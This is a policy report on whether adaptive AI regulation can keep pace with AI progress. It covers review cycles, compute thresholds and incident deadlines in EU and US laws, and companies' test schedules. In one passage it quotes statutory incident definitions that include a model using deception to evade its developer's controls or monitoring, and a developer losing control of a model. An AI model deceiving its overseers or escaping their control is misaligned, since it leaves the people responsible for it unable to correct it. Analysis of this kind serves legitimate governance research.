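# The assumption of gradual AI progress in adaptive AI regulation

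## What is adaptive regulation, and what does it assume about the pace of change?

Adaptive regulation is a method for writing rules about things that rule-makers do not yet understand well. The regulator sets a provisional rule, watches its effects, and revises it at intervals as knowledge grows. US agencies use versions of the method for air pollution, medicines and aircraft safety. Legislators have borrowed it for laws on artificial intelligence (AI), often by including a clause that requires a review after a few years. The method appeals to them because AI systems keep changing, experts disagree about how they will develop, and a mistaken rule does less damage if it will be revised.

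Revising rules helps only if the regulator notices a change and can act on it before it does harm. Adaptive AI regulation therefore assumes that AI capability rises slowly and visibly enough for institutions to observe it and respond in time. This report calls that the incremental-progress assumption. Other fields relied on versions of it long before AI policy existed, and they illustrate the role it plays in regulation.

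### Adaptive management

In 1978 the ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues published *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*. Ruhl (2005), in *Regulation by Adaptive Management*, traces all the later literature back to this book. Holling's group saw ecosystems as constantly changing, so a manager who studies a river only once will soon be relying on outdated information. They proposed that managers follow a repeating cycle, which Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, divide into eight steps. The agency defines the problem, sets goals, records a baseline, models how the system works, chooses actions, carries them out, monitors the results, and then evaluates them and starts again.

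American administrative law discourages agencies from revising their rules. Before a rule takes effect, the agency has to assemble its evidence, take public comments and prepare for a lawsuit, so it has little wish to reopen the question afterward. Ruhl describes this as deciding at the "front end". Adaptive management moves part of the decision to the "back end", when results are available.

Craig and Ruhl favour the method, but only for problems with high uncertainty, high controllability and low risk, where risk means the chance that an experiment leads to irreversible harm. When uncertainty is low, an agency has little to learn, and when controllability is low, it can do little with what it learns. Their model case is an agency that runs a chain of dams. The agency does not know how a long release of water will affect the river's ecology, but it can open and close the gates quickly and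 at will. As long as it monitors the river, it can adjust the flow before a problem becomes serious.

The argument depends mostly on that "before". They contrast this with the approval of a new medicine, which they call a "light switch" decision, where the regulator wants most of the uncertainty gone before the public takes the drug. Adaptive methods become useful later, when long-term side effects may emerge and the regulator can still restrict use.

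### Planned adaptation, and how rare it is

Many governments promise to revisit their rules. "Planned adaptation", a term from McCray, Oye and Petersen's *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), is stricter. It covers only programmes in which the government has committed in advance to re-examining the rule from scratch and somebody is systematically trying to produce new evidence for that re-examination.

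McCray and colleagues looked for such programmes in US federal regulation, mainly in health, safety and the environment. There was some reason to expect many, since Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton had all told agencies to review their existing rules. The researchers assembled 32 initiatives, of which five qualified, from an earlier compilation of agency reports and their own enquiries among lawyers and officials.

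More than half of the 32 dropped out because the researchers could not confirm that the initiative had ever happened, or because it touched only minor requirements. Six of these were policy statements that promised a review every two, three or five years. Some agencies had changed rules without gathering new evidence, while others had gathered evidence but changed no rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published an active series of studies on its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used a study to adjust a rule.

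The five that qualified covered air pollution, air safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. McCray and colleagues consider the air pollution programme the most developed. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common pollutants, and Congress in 1977 ordered a fresh scientific review of each limit every five years. As the programme worked when they studied it, a review ran like this:

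1. Research staff at the EPA draft a long document that summarises everything known about the pollutant's effects on health.
2. A committee of outside scientists checks that the document is sound and up to date. It works at some distance from the office that runs pollution control.
3. Policy officials then consider whether the evidence justifies a different limit, and make a recommendation.
4. The head of the EPA decides whether to tighten the limit, relax it or leave it alone.

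For fine particles of soot and dust, Congress added a ten-year research programme to inform upcoming reviews. Early policy had targeted visible black smoke, and the standard measured the total quantity of particles in the air. When studies found that smaller particles had the strongest link to illness, the EPA substantially rewrote the standard around particles under 10 micrometres across, and later around those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling particles accounts for roughly two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US federal regulation, although these estimates are very uncertain.

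Even in this programme, the EPA repeatedly missed the five-year schedule, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to.

Air safety regulation adapts in response to accidents rather than on a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams of investigators ready to go to any civil aviation accident, finds the probable cause, and recommends changes to the separate agency that certifies aircraft. The system is planned in that the investigators are in place before anyone knows what they will investigate. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics accused the regulator of resisting the board's advice.

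The survey was preliminary, covered only one country and relied partly on informal searching, so the count of five is uncertain. The pattern behind it seems more reliable. In the air pollution, air safety and drug cases, the push for planned adaptation came from outside the agency. Agencies had understandable reasons to resist, because changing rules are harder to enforce and reviews use up limited budgets. The lesson for AI law is that a review clause is only a commitment to look again, and someone still has to pay for the evidence and make sure the review happens.

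Soot also differs from AI in a way that the success of the air programme can hide. Soot does roughly the same damage to lungs from one decade to the next. Mostly the science changes between reviews, so when a review is late, people die, but the hazard is still the same one. McCray and colleagues could even suggest that a review cycle longer than five years might be enough. With AI, both the science and the technology itself change between reviews.

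### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulators adopt provisional rules when they know little about a technology, and the usual explanation comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar who published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Early in a technology's life, a government could steer it easily, but nobody yet knows which effects will be harmful. By the time the harms are clear, firms, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, which makes it harder to steer. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, quotes Collingridge on the problem regulators face early on: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

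Adaptive regulation tries to cope with both halves of the dilemma. The government takes modest action early, learns, and keeps the means to correct itself. According to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge wanted something close to this, although his advice covered the choice of technology as well as the choice of rule. He preferred options that stay easy to correct, and he distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units and high fixed costs. On his account, a decision tolerates error well when people can discover and fix a mistake quickly and the mistake does little harm in the meantime.

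Societies have successfully controlled some technologies, which would be impossible if the dilemma were literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety policy, offers an explanation. New technologies often do damage through familiar mechanisms, so regulators can act without understanding everything about them. For example, a novel engine still emits gases that chemists understand. Regulators usually start late and then catch up. For nuclear power and civil aviation, engineers instead built in layers of redundant protection beforehand, because they could not wait to learn from catastrophes.

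The article cautions that catching up late counts as a success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible loss occurs during the delay. Its list of hard cases also includes technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits that description fairly well. People disagree about how early a government should act on such a technology, but both sides need to know what the wait-and-revise strategy assumes.

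### Finding the assumption a plan rests on

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for this kind of question. The US Army had been planning decades ahead by extrapolating trends, which works tolerably in a stable world but badly after an event like the collapse of the Soviet Union. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed starting from the plan and asking what has to be true for it to work.

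Most assumptions in a plan are trivial or safe. The ones to worry about are both vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could overturn them, and load-bearing, meaning that their failure would force a major change of plan. For each of these, the planner looks for signposts. A signpost is "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of ...". The planner also considers shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedges, which are taken now to limit the damage if it fails. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, the later book on the method, Dewar gives the example of someone with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to the garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's car is a hedge.

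Royal Dutch/Shell's planning for the Troll gas field shows how these parts work together. The company was considering a very expensive platform there, and the plan depended on gas prices staying high. Shell's planners saw that a political thaw could open Western Europe to cheap Soviet gas. They chose signposts to watch for, including the rise of reformers such as Mikhail Gorbachev. As hedges, Shell worked to cut the platform's cost and held back from buying rivals at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier. This example was chosen after its success was known, and Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term result can prove a planning method right.

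Dewar and colleagues' most useful tool for AI policy is a short test of whether an action can wait. The planner first asks whether there will be warning that the assumption is failing. If warning is likely, the next question is whether it will come early enough for the action to take effect. If warning is unlikely, the next question is whether the planner could still act fast enough once the assumption has plainly failed. If the answer to this second question is no in either case, the planner should consider acting now. Dewar and colleagues set out the test for shaping actions, but the logic also applies to hedges. As an example of a missing warning, they cite the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, in which the performance of anti-tank weapons came as a surprise on the battlefield.

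Applied to AI, the test compares warning time with response time. Warning time runs from when a signpost appears to when the capability it warns of arrives. Response time runs from when a capability changes to when a rule or order takes effect, and it includes detection, decision and compliance.

### Three claims inside one assumption

Adaptive AI regulation depends on the assumption that AI progress is incremental. That assumption combines three claims, any of which can fail while the others hold: change is visible, change is slow relative to the regulatory response, and regulators can correct the errors made in the meantime.

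A regulator can measure carefully and still miss an important change. While the EPA was recording the total weight of particles in the air, even perfectly accurate instruments could miss the fraction that mattered most for health. In AI, a company might train a much stronger model and use it only internally, and a regulator who tracked public releases would not see the improvement.

Regulation can adapt too slowly even when everyone can see the change it needs to respond to. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy targets for cars that ran to 2025, with a review due in 2017. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from a risk-governance institute, records that oil prices then fell far below the forecasts behind the targets, which put the programme's economic justification in doubt before the review had begun. Ordinary rulemaking adds its own delay. Ruhl cites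 a study of nearly 400 federal rules from late 2003, in which the average time from proposal to final rule was 322 days, or 472 days when the agency changed its proposal significantly. An AI capability that spread within a year could be in wide use before a rule responding to it was final.

Correction can also fail. IRGC lists thalidomide as a cautionary example. Withdrawing the drug prevented new birth defects but did nothing for the children already born with them. The nearest AI equivalent is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If the model later proves dangerous, a regulator can forbid further distribution but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

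Keeping the claims separate matters because they call for different fixes. Better access and measurement help a regulator see problems, but they do little for one that sees a problem and lacks the power to act for two years. The claims also trade off against one another, since a slow response is tolerable when mistakes are easy to reverse, but even a fast one may come too late when they are permanent.

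For AI, the claim about slowness is the most contested, and people arguing over it often confuse jumps with accelerations. A jump is a gain in capability far above what the earlier trend predicted for that period. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, with or without a jump. After a single jump, progress may return to its old pace, and the regulator can catch up, though late. If progress keeps accelerating, each fixed interval between reviews contains more change than the last, so a regulator who falls behind tends to stay behind.

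The main reason to expect an acceleration is AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. This may lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Automation does not guarantee a strong loop, because AI tools could take over most of the programming in a laboratory without much speeding up some slower step, such as waiting for a large experiment to finish.

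## Where do current AI laws rely on gradual progress?

Four laws in Europe and the United States place duties on the developers of the most capable AI models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Each sets deadlines of different lengths. A developer has hours or days to report an accident and months to summarise the risks of the models it uses internally, while a year or more can pass before anyone has to reconsider the rules themselves. The shortest deadlines mostly start after harm has occurred, and the longer ones work only if the technology still resembles what legislators had in mind when the next summary or review is due.

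California and New York regulate "frontier" models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Illinois legislators modelled their law on those two. The AI Act is broader. It bans some practices, regulates "high-risk" uses such as facial identification by police and software that screens job applicants, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

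### Reporting an accident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows 72 hours instead of 15 days, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. This makes it harder to delay reporting with a long internal investigation. Illinois has the same 72-hour and 24-hour limits, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

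These deadlines are short compared with the time ordinary federal rulemaking takes. A government that hears of an accident within three days can at least start thinking about a response.

The weakness is in what counts as an incident. California and New York use the same four definitions:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. "Catastrophic" here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage.
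- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. A developer would have no incident to report if its new model turned out far more capable than anyone had predicted, or if its weights had been stolen but the theft had not yet led to an injury. The deadlines speed up the response to an accident but give little warning of one.

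The European rules are broader here. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show how they comply with the AI Act. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that signatories must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including serious cybersecurity breaches that affect a model the company never releases.

### Reviewing the rule

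The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out two review cycles for the AI Act. Each year the Commission, the EU's executive, has to assess whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it has to report on wider questions, such as whether the high-risk list needs new areas.

The Commission has completed one yearly review, which is the best evidence so far of how the slower review schedules work in practice. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so a yearly schedule would put the first review around August 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) arrived on 20 May 2026.

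Its evidence was even older, ending on 31 May 2025, almost a year before publication. The Commission's staff went through 3,791 incidents from a database that draws mostly on media coverage, set aside those that described only hypothetical risks, and examined about 30% of the total more closely. To add a new use to the high-risk list, the Commission wanted a "demonstrable and comparable risk" and did not consider technological novelty sufficient. That standard makes sense for a use like tenant screening, where early complaints reveal a problem before it has spread widely. It offers much less protection against a capability whose first serious incident is very large.

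Most national governments that responded thought it was too early to change either list, because they had no experience enforcing them. One suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission judged that existing cybersecurity law seemed to cover the risk and marked the idea for monitoring.

The review did find one clear gap. The Act did not prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Only new legislation can change the list of banned practices, but a bill to amend the Act was already under negotiation, and the EU added the prohibition to it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) was adopted on 8 July, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026. That is 18 months after the last incident in the Commission's sample, even though the harm was already widespread and well publicised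 and a suitable bill was available. Later reviews may go faster once national authorities have cases to learn from.

The European Union postponed the AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the same reason, it postponed the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. The first broad evaluation of the Act is also due on 2 August 2028, so evaluators will have at most eight months' experience of the first set of rules and none of the second.

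The American reviews are narrower. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the state legislature whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature can ignore these recommendations. New York's regulator has a wider remit. Its yearly report, starting in 2028, must include any changes it recommends to the law as a whole.

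Both states also collect incident reports and regular risk summaries, evidence that could inform those recommendations. This brings them closer to planned adaptation than most of the programmes McCray and colleagues surveyed, although neither state has yet had to show that the evidence changes a rule.

Illinois will instead require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 1 January 2028, a requirement that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes as the first of its kind in the US. The auditors will check whether developers comply with the law, but their mandate doesn't include assessing whether the law still fits the technology. The duty to maintain a safety framework also starts in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the first audits may examine new frameworks.

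| Law | Review interval | Reporting deadline | What starts the reporting duty | Who can change the rule without new legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yearly for banned practices and high-risk uses; wider evaluation by 2 August 2028, then every four years | Without undue delay | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The Commission, for the computing threshold and the high-risk uses, but not for banned practices |
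| California SB 53 | Yearly recommendations on three definitions, first due by 1 January 2027 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | Nobody, for the definitions; the Office of Emergency Services can accept equivalent federal incident rules |
| New York RAISE Act | Yearly report with recommended changes, from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | A new state office can make rules, but the definition of a frontier model is in the statute |
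| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audits, from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A critical safety incident | The definitions are in the statute, and auditors cannot change them |

### Changing a rule quickly

The EU can change some of its rules much faster than the review schedule suggests. The AI Act lets the Commission amend certain provisions by "delegated act", a measure that takes effect unless other EU institutions object. Under Article 51(3), for example, the Commission can change the amount of training compute above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

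After the Commission adopts the change, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. Either can block the change within three months or extend that period by another three. The wait after adoption is normally three months and at most six, but the change can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission early that they will not object.

Drafting and consultation take additional time. The power also has limits, because the Commission can add a high-risk use only within the eight areas the Act already lists, and only if the new use is at least as risky as those on the list. Still, no American state regulator has an equivalent power over its threshold. The Commission can also classify an individual model as posing systemic risk because of what it can do, whatever its training compute, and can restrict or withdraw a model.

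New York's law is the next most flexible. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a lawyers' alert, reports that the final version gives rulemaking authority to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. A state agency normally cannot change a number that the legislature has written into a statute, so the office will probably have more freedom over reporting procedures than over which models the law covers. In California, even a well-founded recommendation to change a definition cannot take effect until the legislature passes a bill.

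The Act sets no date for revising the code of practice, and leaves the EU's AI Office to encourage a review when it judges one appropriate. Between revisions, according to Kwon and Casper, a company that has signed the code has to update its report on a model when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because the company has given it new tools or more computing power to run on. This is the only duty in the four laws that is triggered by a change in capability rather than by a date. But the company itself judges which changes are material, and a series of small ones may never seem to qualify.

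### Thresholds that go stale

Whether these rules apply to a model depends mainly on its training compute. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

The choice was reasonable when legislators made it. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that for several years capability rose mainly because developers scaled up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. Performance improved fairly predictably as compute and data grew. Very few companies could afford the largest training runs, which needed scarce chips, so a regulator who tracked compute could tell roughly who was about to build a powerful model.

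Caputo worries that progress can come from sources other than larger training runs. Reasoning models, for instance, get better results by using more computing power on each problem when they are run. Caputo wrote in January 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs, and acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether pretraining had reached a limit. The legal argument does not depend on whether it had, because a compute threshold becomes less accurate whenever a substantial share of progress comes from something it does not count.

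The compute thresholds in California's and New York's laws cover the original training run as well as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes to a model. They do not cover the compute a model uses in operation. A company could therefore make its system considerably more capable by letting it work longer on each task, or by running many copies together, without moving closer to the threshold.

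Better training methods also make a compute threshold less effective over time. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. Matching a model that just crosses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations next year and 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. The new model would be just as dangerous but would fall outside the law. A developer that trained it from scratch would not have to report incidents involving it, because SB 53 only encourages reports about models below the threshold.

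If efficiency improves steadily at that rate, a yearly recommendation followed by a new bill might update the law in time. But a sudden gain could put powerful models outside the law's scope well before the next recommendation.

The problem is smaller for the leading companies, as long as they keep training above the compute threshold, because their models remain covered however the next improvement comes about. But a regulator then learns very little from the threshold, since companies owe the same reports for all models above it, and those models can differ enormously in capability. To distinguish between them, California and New York rely on capability thresholds that each company writes for itself.

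The EU can also classify a model by its capabilities, but Caputo doubts that this will replace the compute threshold in practice. The AI Office has limited staff and cannot evaluate every general-purpose model, so Caputo expects it to rely on the threshold and a short list of well-known companies. That approach would work while only a few companies can build frontier models, but it would work less well if cheaper methods let many more do so.

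### Models that stay inside the company

California and New York also rely on gradual progress by tying transparency reports to a model's release. A developer must publish its report on a new model by the time it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. If a company finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in September, the public report is not due until September.

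Internal deployment matters more for AI than for most products. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that companies first use the systems relevant to automating AI R&D internally. This automation could therefore advance a long way before outsiders notice. Kwon and Casper add that companies often run their internal models with fewer safeguards and more access, including permission to change code and launch training runs.

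The California and New York laws both require a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and how it reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of this risk every three months. These are the most frequent scheduled reports Kwon and Casper found in the frameworks they compared.

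Kwon and Casper also found several ways in which a rapidly improving internal system could go unnoticed. Neither statute defines "extensively", so it is unclear when research becomes regulated use. The state receives a summary without the underlying test results, and neither law provides for an independent check of it. The company decides which changes are large enough to disclose between reports. In their example, a company assesses a system in January and then adjusts it every day through February. By March the system may be substantially more capable, even though no single change was large enough to trigger a disclosure.

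Even the three-month interval is flexible. A developer in California can replace it with another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the state in writing, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree. New York also requires large developers to register, so the regulator learns who they are but not which models they are running internally.

European law is less clear about models that companies use only internally. The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, and one of its recitals treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its provider has built it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would probably cover most internal models in serious use, though nobody has tested that reading. Even if it does, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes for a model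 that stays internal. The detailed model reports under the code are due when a company places a model on the market.

Chan and colleagues similarly write that existing mandatory reporting frameworks in general either do not adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or do not specify which indicators the company has to report. A regulator could receive every summary on time and still lack the consistent figures needed to tell whether progress was speeding up.

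Developers constantly run unfinished models in ordinary research, and Kwon and Casper accept that closing the gap with a badly drawn line could burden that work or discourage useful experiments. The vagueness of "extensively" may be partly a deliberate compromise. Illinois's audit requirement, enacted after Kwon and Casper wrote, will add the outside check they found missing in California and New York, but only once a year, starting in 2028.

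## How fast must AI improve to outrun a review cycle?

Whether a yearly audit of a technology is frequent enough depends on how long a government takes to respond to a change and how far the technology advances in the meantime.

### How long a response takes

Response time, L, is the sum of five stages:

L = detection + analysis + decision + legal process + compliance

First, somebody has to notice that AI capabilities have changed. Staff then work out whether the change matters and what the government could do about it, and an official or a legislature decides how to respond. Next comes the legal process, which includes consultation, mandatory waiting periods and any lawsuit that suspends the rule. Finally, companies have to comply, which may mean rewriting a document or building a secure facility.

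A three-year response might consist of 3 months of detection, 12 of analysis, 3 of decision, 12 of legal process and 6 of compliance. The split is invented, but the total is realistic for a major American rule. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 16 rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The sample was too small to represent all federal rules, but other counts are similar. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) gives an average of about 2.5 years for economically significant rules, and almost four at the EPA. When an agency also asks for comments before drafting a proposal, the average is 4.4 years, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*.

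These counts leave out the first and last stages, because they start when an agency begins work on a rule or lists it as planned and stop when it issues the final text. GAO also found that the agencies had little data on how long their rules took, so a government may not know its own L.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

If AI progresses m times as fast as before, then during a response that takes L years it makes as much progress as it used to make in m × L years.

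| Response time (L) | Earlier pace (m = 1) | Twice the pace (m = 2) | Ten times the pace (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | 6 years | 30 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 20 weeks |

The figures are illustrative. Six months is the longest normal wait for an EU delegated act after its adoption. Two weeks is a guess at how long an emergency order might take if the staff, evidence and legal power were already in place. As for m, Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace. Ten is a speculative value of the kind used in models of accelerating software progress.

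"Twice the pace" is a bigger change than it sounds, because AI progress compounds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates the term with a ninefold yearly gain in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. Doubling that pace would fit two years' gains into one, an 81-fold increase. Over a three-year regulatory response, effective compute would grow 729-fold at the original pace and more than 500,000-fold at the doubled pace. Capability doesn't rise in proportion to effective compute, but a rule based on tests of a model from the start of those three years would probably still fit a model from the end badly.

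The formula also treats m as constant. If the pace instead doubled after each year, a three-year response would span 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 years of progress at the earlier pace.

### When a signpost comes early enough

A signpost is useful only if its warning time is longer than the response time, both measured from when the signpost appears. Suppose it appears when a dangerous capability is still one year away at the earlier pace. If m is 1, the regulator has twelve months. If m is 2, it has six months, and if m is 10, about five weeks. A six-month response would be fast enough in the first case, would leave no margin in the second and would come too late in the third. Faster progress shortens the warning time but not the response time, because a comment period still takes just as long.

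More generally, if the capability is G years away at the earlier pace when a signpost appears, the warning time is G/m. This exceeds the response time L only if G > m × L, so each entry in the table is also the minimum number of years ahead, at the earlier pace, that a signpost has to appear. If a response takes three years and progress is twice as fast as before, that minimum is six years. A regulator can look for earlier signs, but these are usually less reliable, so acting on them will sometimes mean responding to false alarms.

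OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) imagined an emergency in which staff forecast that a model would reach "critical" hacking ability within six months, once its training finished. The company had less warning in a real case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the critical level, at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days.

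OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. It had some earlier warning, because it had rated previous models one level below critical. Failing to rule out a capability is also weaker evidence than finding it. But the model already existed when the latest warning came. OpenAI could act within days because it controlled the model, whereas a regulator with a six-month process would have acted six months late.

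### Three ways to fail

The simplest failure is a single jump between two reviews. If the jump comes at a random moment, the next review is on average half an interval away, which is six months with yearly reviews and about six weeks with quarterly ones. Quarterly reviews shorten only the detection stage, so if the other four stages take 33 months, as in the example above, the average response time falls from 39 months to about 34.

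Steady acceleration is harder to handle. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every year. A regulator who moves from yearly to quarterly reviews gains two years, because by then each quarter contains as much progress as a whole year did at the start. The regulator would have to keep shortening the interval, and would soon be starting each review before anyone had acted on the last one.

More frequent reviews don't help regulators detect hidden progress. A regulator who studies only public releases will miss a company's internal models, whether it checks every week or every year. Detecting that progress requires access to the internal models. Without it, outsiders can also mistake gradual progress for a sudden jump, because a single release can reveal several hidden steps at once.

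### How AI companies timed their tests

AI companies faced a small version of this problem when they wrote their first safety policies, because a model in training might cross a dangerous threshold between tests. They decided to schedule tests partly by progress instead of by the calendar, which in principle works even if progress accelerates.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Unlike the compute thresholds in current law, effective compute accounts for better training methods.

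As a safety buffer, Anthropic aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that just missed triggering one test would have four times as much effective compute by the next, still a factor of 1.5 short of the danger level. That margin was meant to let training continue safely while staff ran the tests.

The buffer is a fixed increase in effective compute, so how long it lasts depends on the pace of growth. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's later example, the whole buffer would last about ten months and the remaining margin about two. At twice that pace, both would last half as long. Some safeguards take much longer to prepare. Anthropic guessed that protecting a more advanced class of models from theft by governments would require "multiple years of advance planning".

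Anthropic responded to the mismatch by promising to pause training if a model came close to a threshold before the safeguards were ready. A pause sets m to zero for the company's own models, so even a slow response can finish in time. A regulator can use this approach only if it has the authority to order a pause, and a company that pauses alone does not slow its competitors.

The other early policies used different intervals. Google aimed in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The tests were meant to give warning before a model came within one such interval of a critical level. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

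These timetables were hard to keep. An October 2024 entry on the web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reviews the policy's first year. Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late, and it extended the three-month interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it acknowledged that existing techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, so the safety margin depended on the assumption of gradual progress.

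A critic argued in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the new wording was also weaker because Anthropic said only that it would "routinely" check whether six months had passed, instead of committing to a full assessment at least every six months.

None of the three companies still schedules its tests mainly by growth in effective compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead ties tests to deployments, including those of major new agents used only internally. The company explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies to check them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) confirmed that this approach was still the foundation of the company's practice.

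Google now assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if their capabilities have increased materially. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company "may" also test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. This is a practical version of the warning-time condition, but it does not commit Google to either step.

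Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It no longer promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do, arguing that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace of AI development.

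Testing before release works well for catching a jump in capability that arrives with a new public model. But outsiders no longer have a fixed figure for how far a model could advance between tests, and they rely more on each company's judgement.

### Can governments speed up too?

So far L has stayed constant, which may be too pessimistic, since governments can use AI too. *Agile AI governance*, by Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga, proposes replacing periodic reviews with continuous monitoring, in which AI agents assess risks as they arise. Banifatemi works for Cognizant, which sells a monitoring platform that the article recommends as an example, but the general idea is sound. AI can search incident reports, run tests overnight, sort thousands of public comments and draft a rule, so detection and analysis could become much faster.

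Other stages take time for reasons that better software does not remove. People affected by a rule need time to understand it and object. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) explains that an American rule must normally wait at least 30 days after publication before taking effect, and a major rule 60 days. Another GAO review found that the Department of Energy allows 75 days for some major rules so that Congress has time to receive and process them. A rule that an agency drafts in an afternoon could still spend a year in litigation, and Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Compliance can also involve construction, hiring and new security research.

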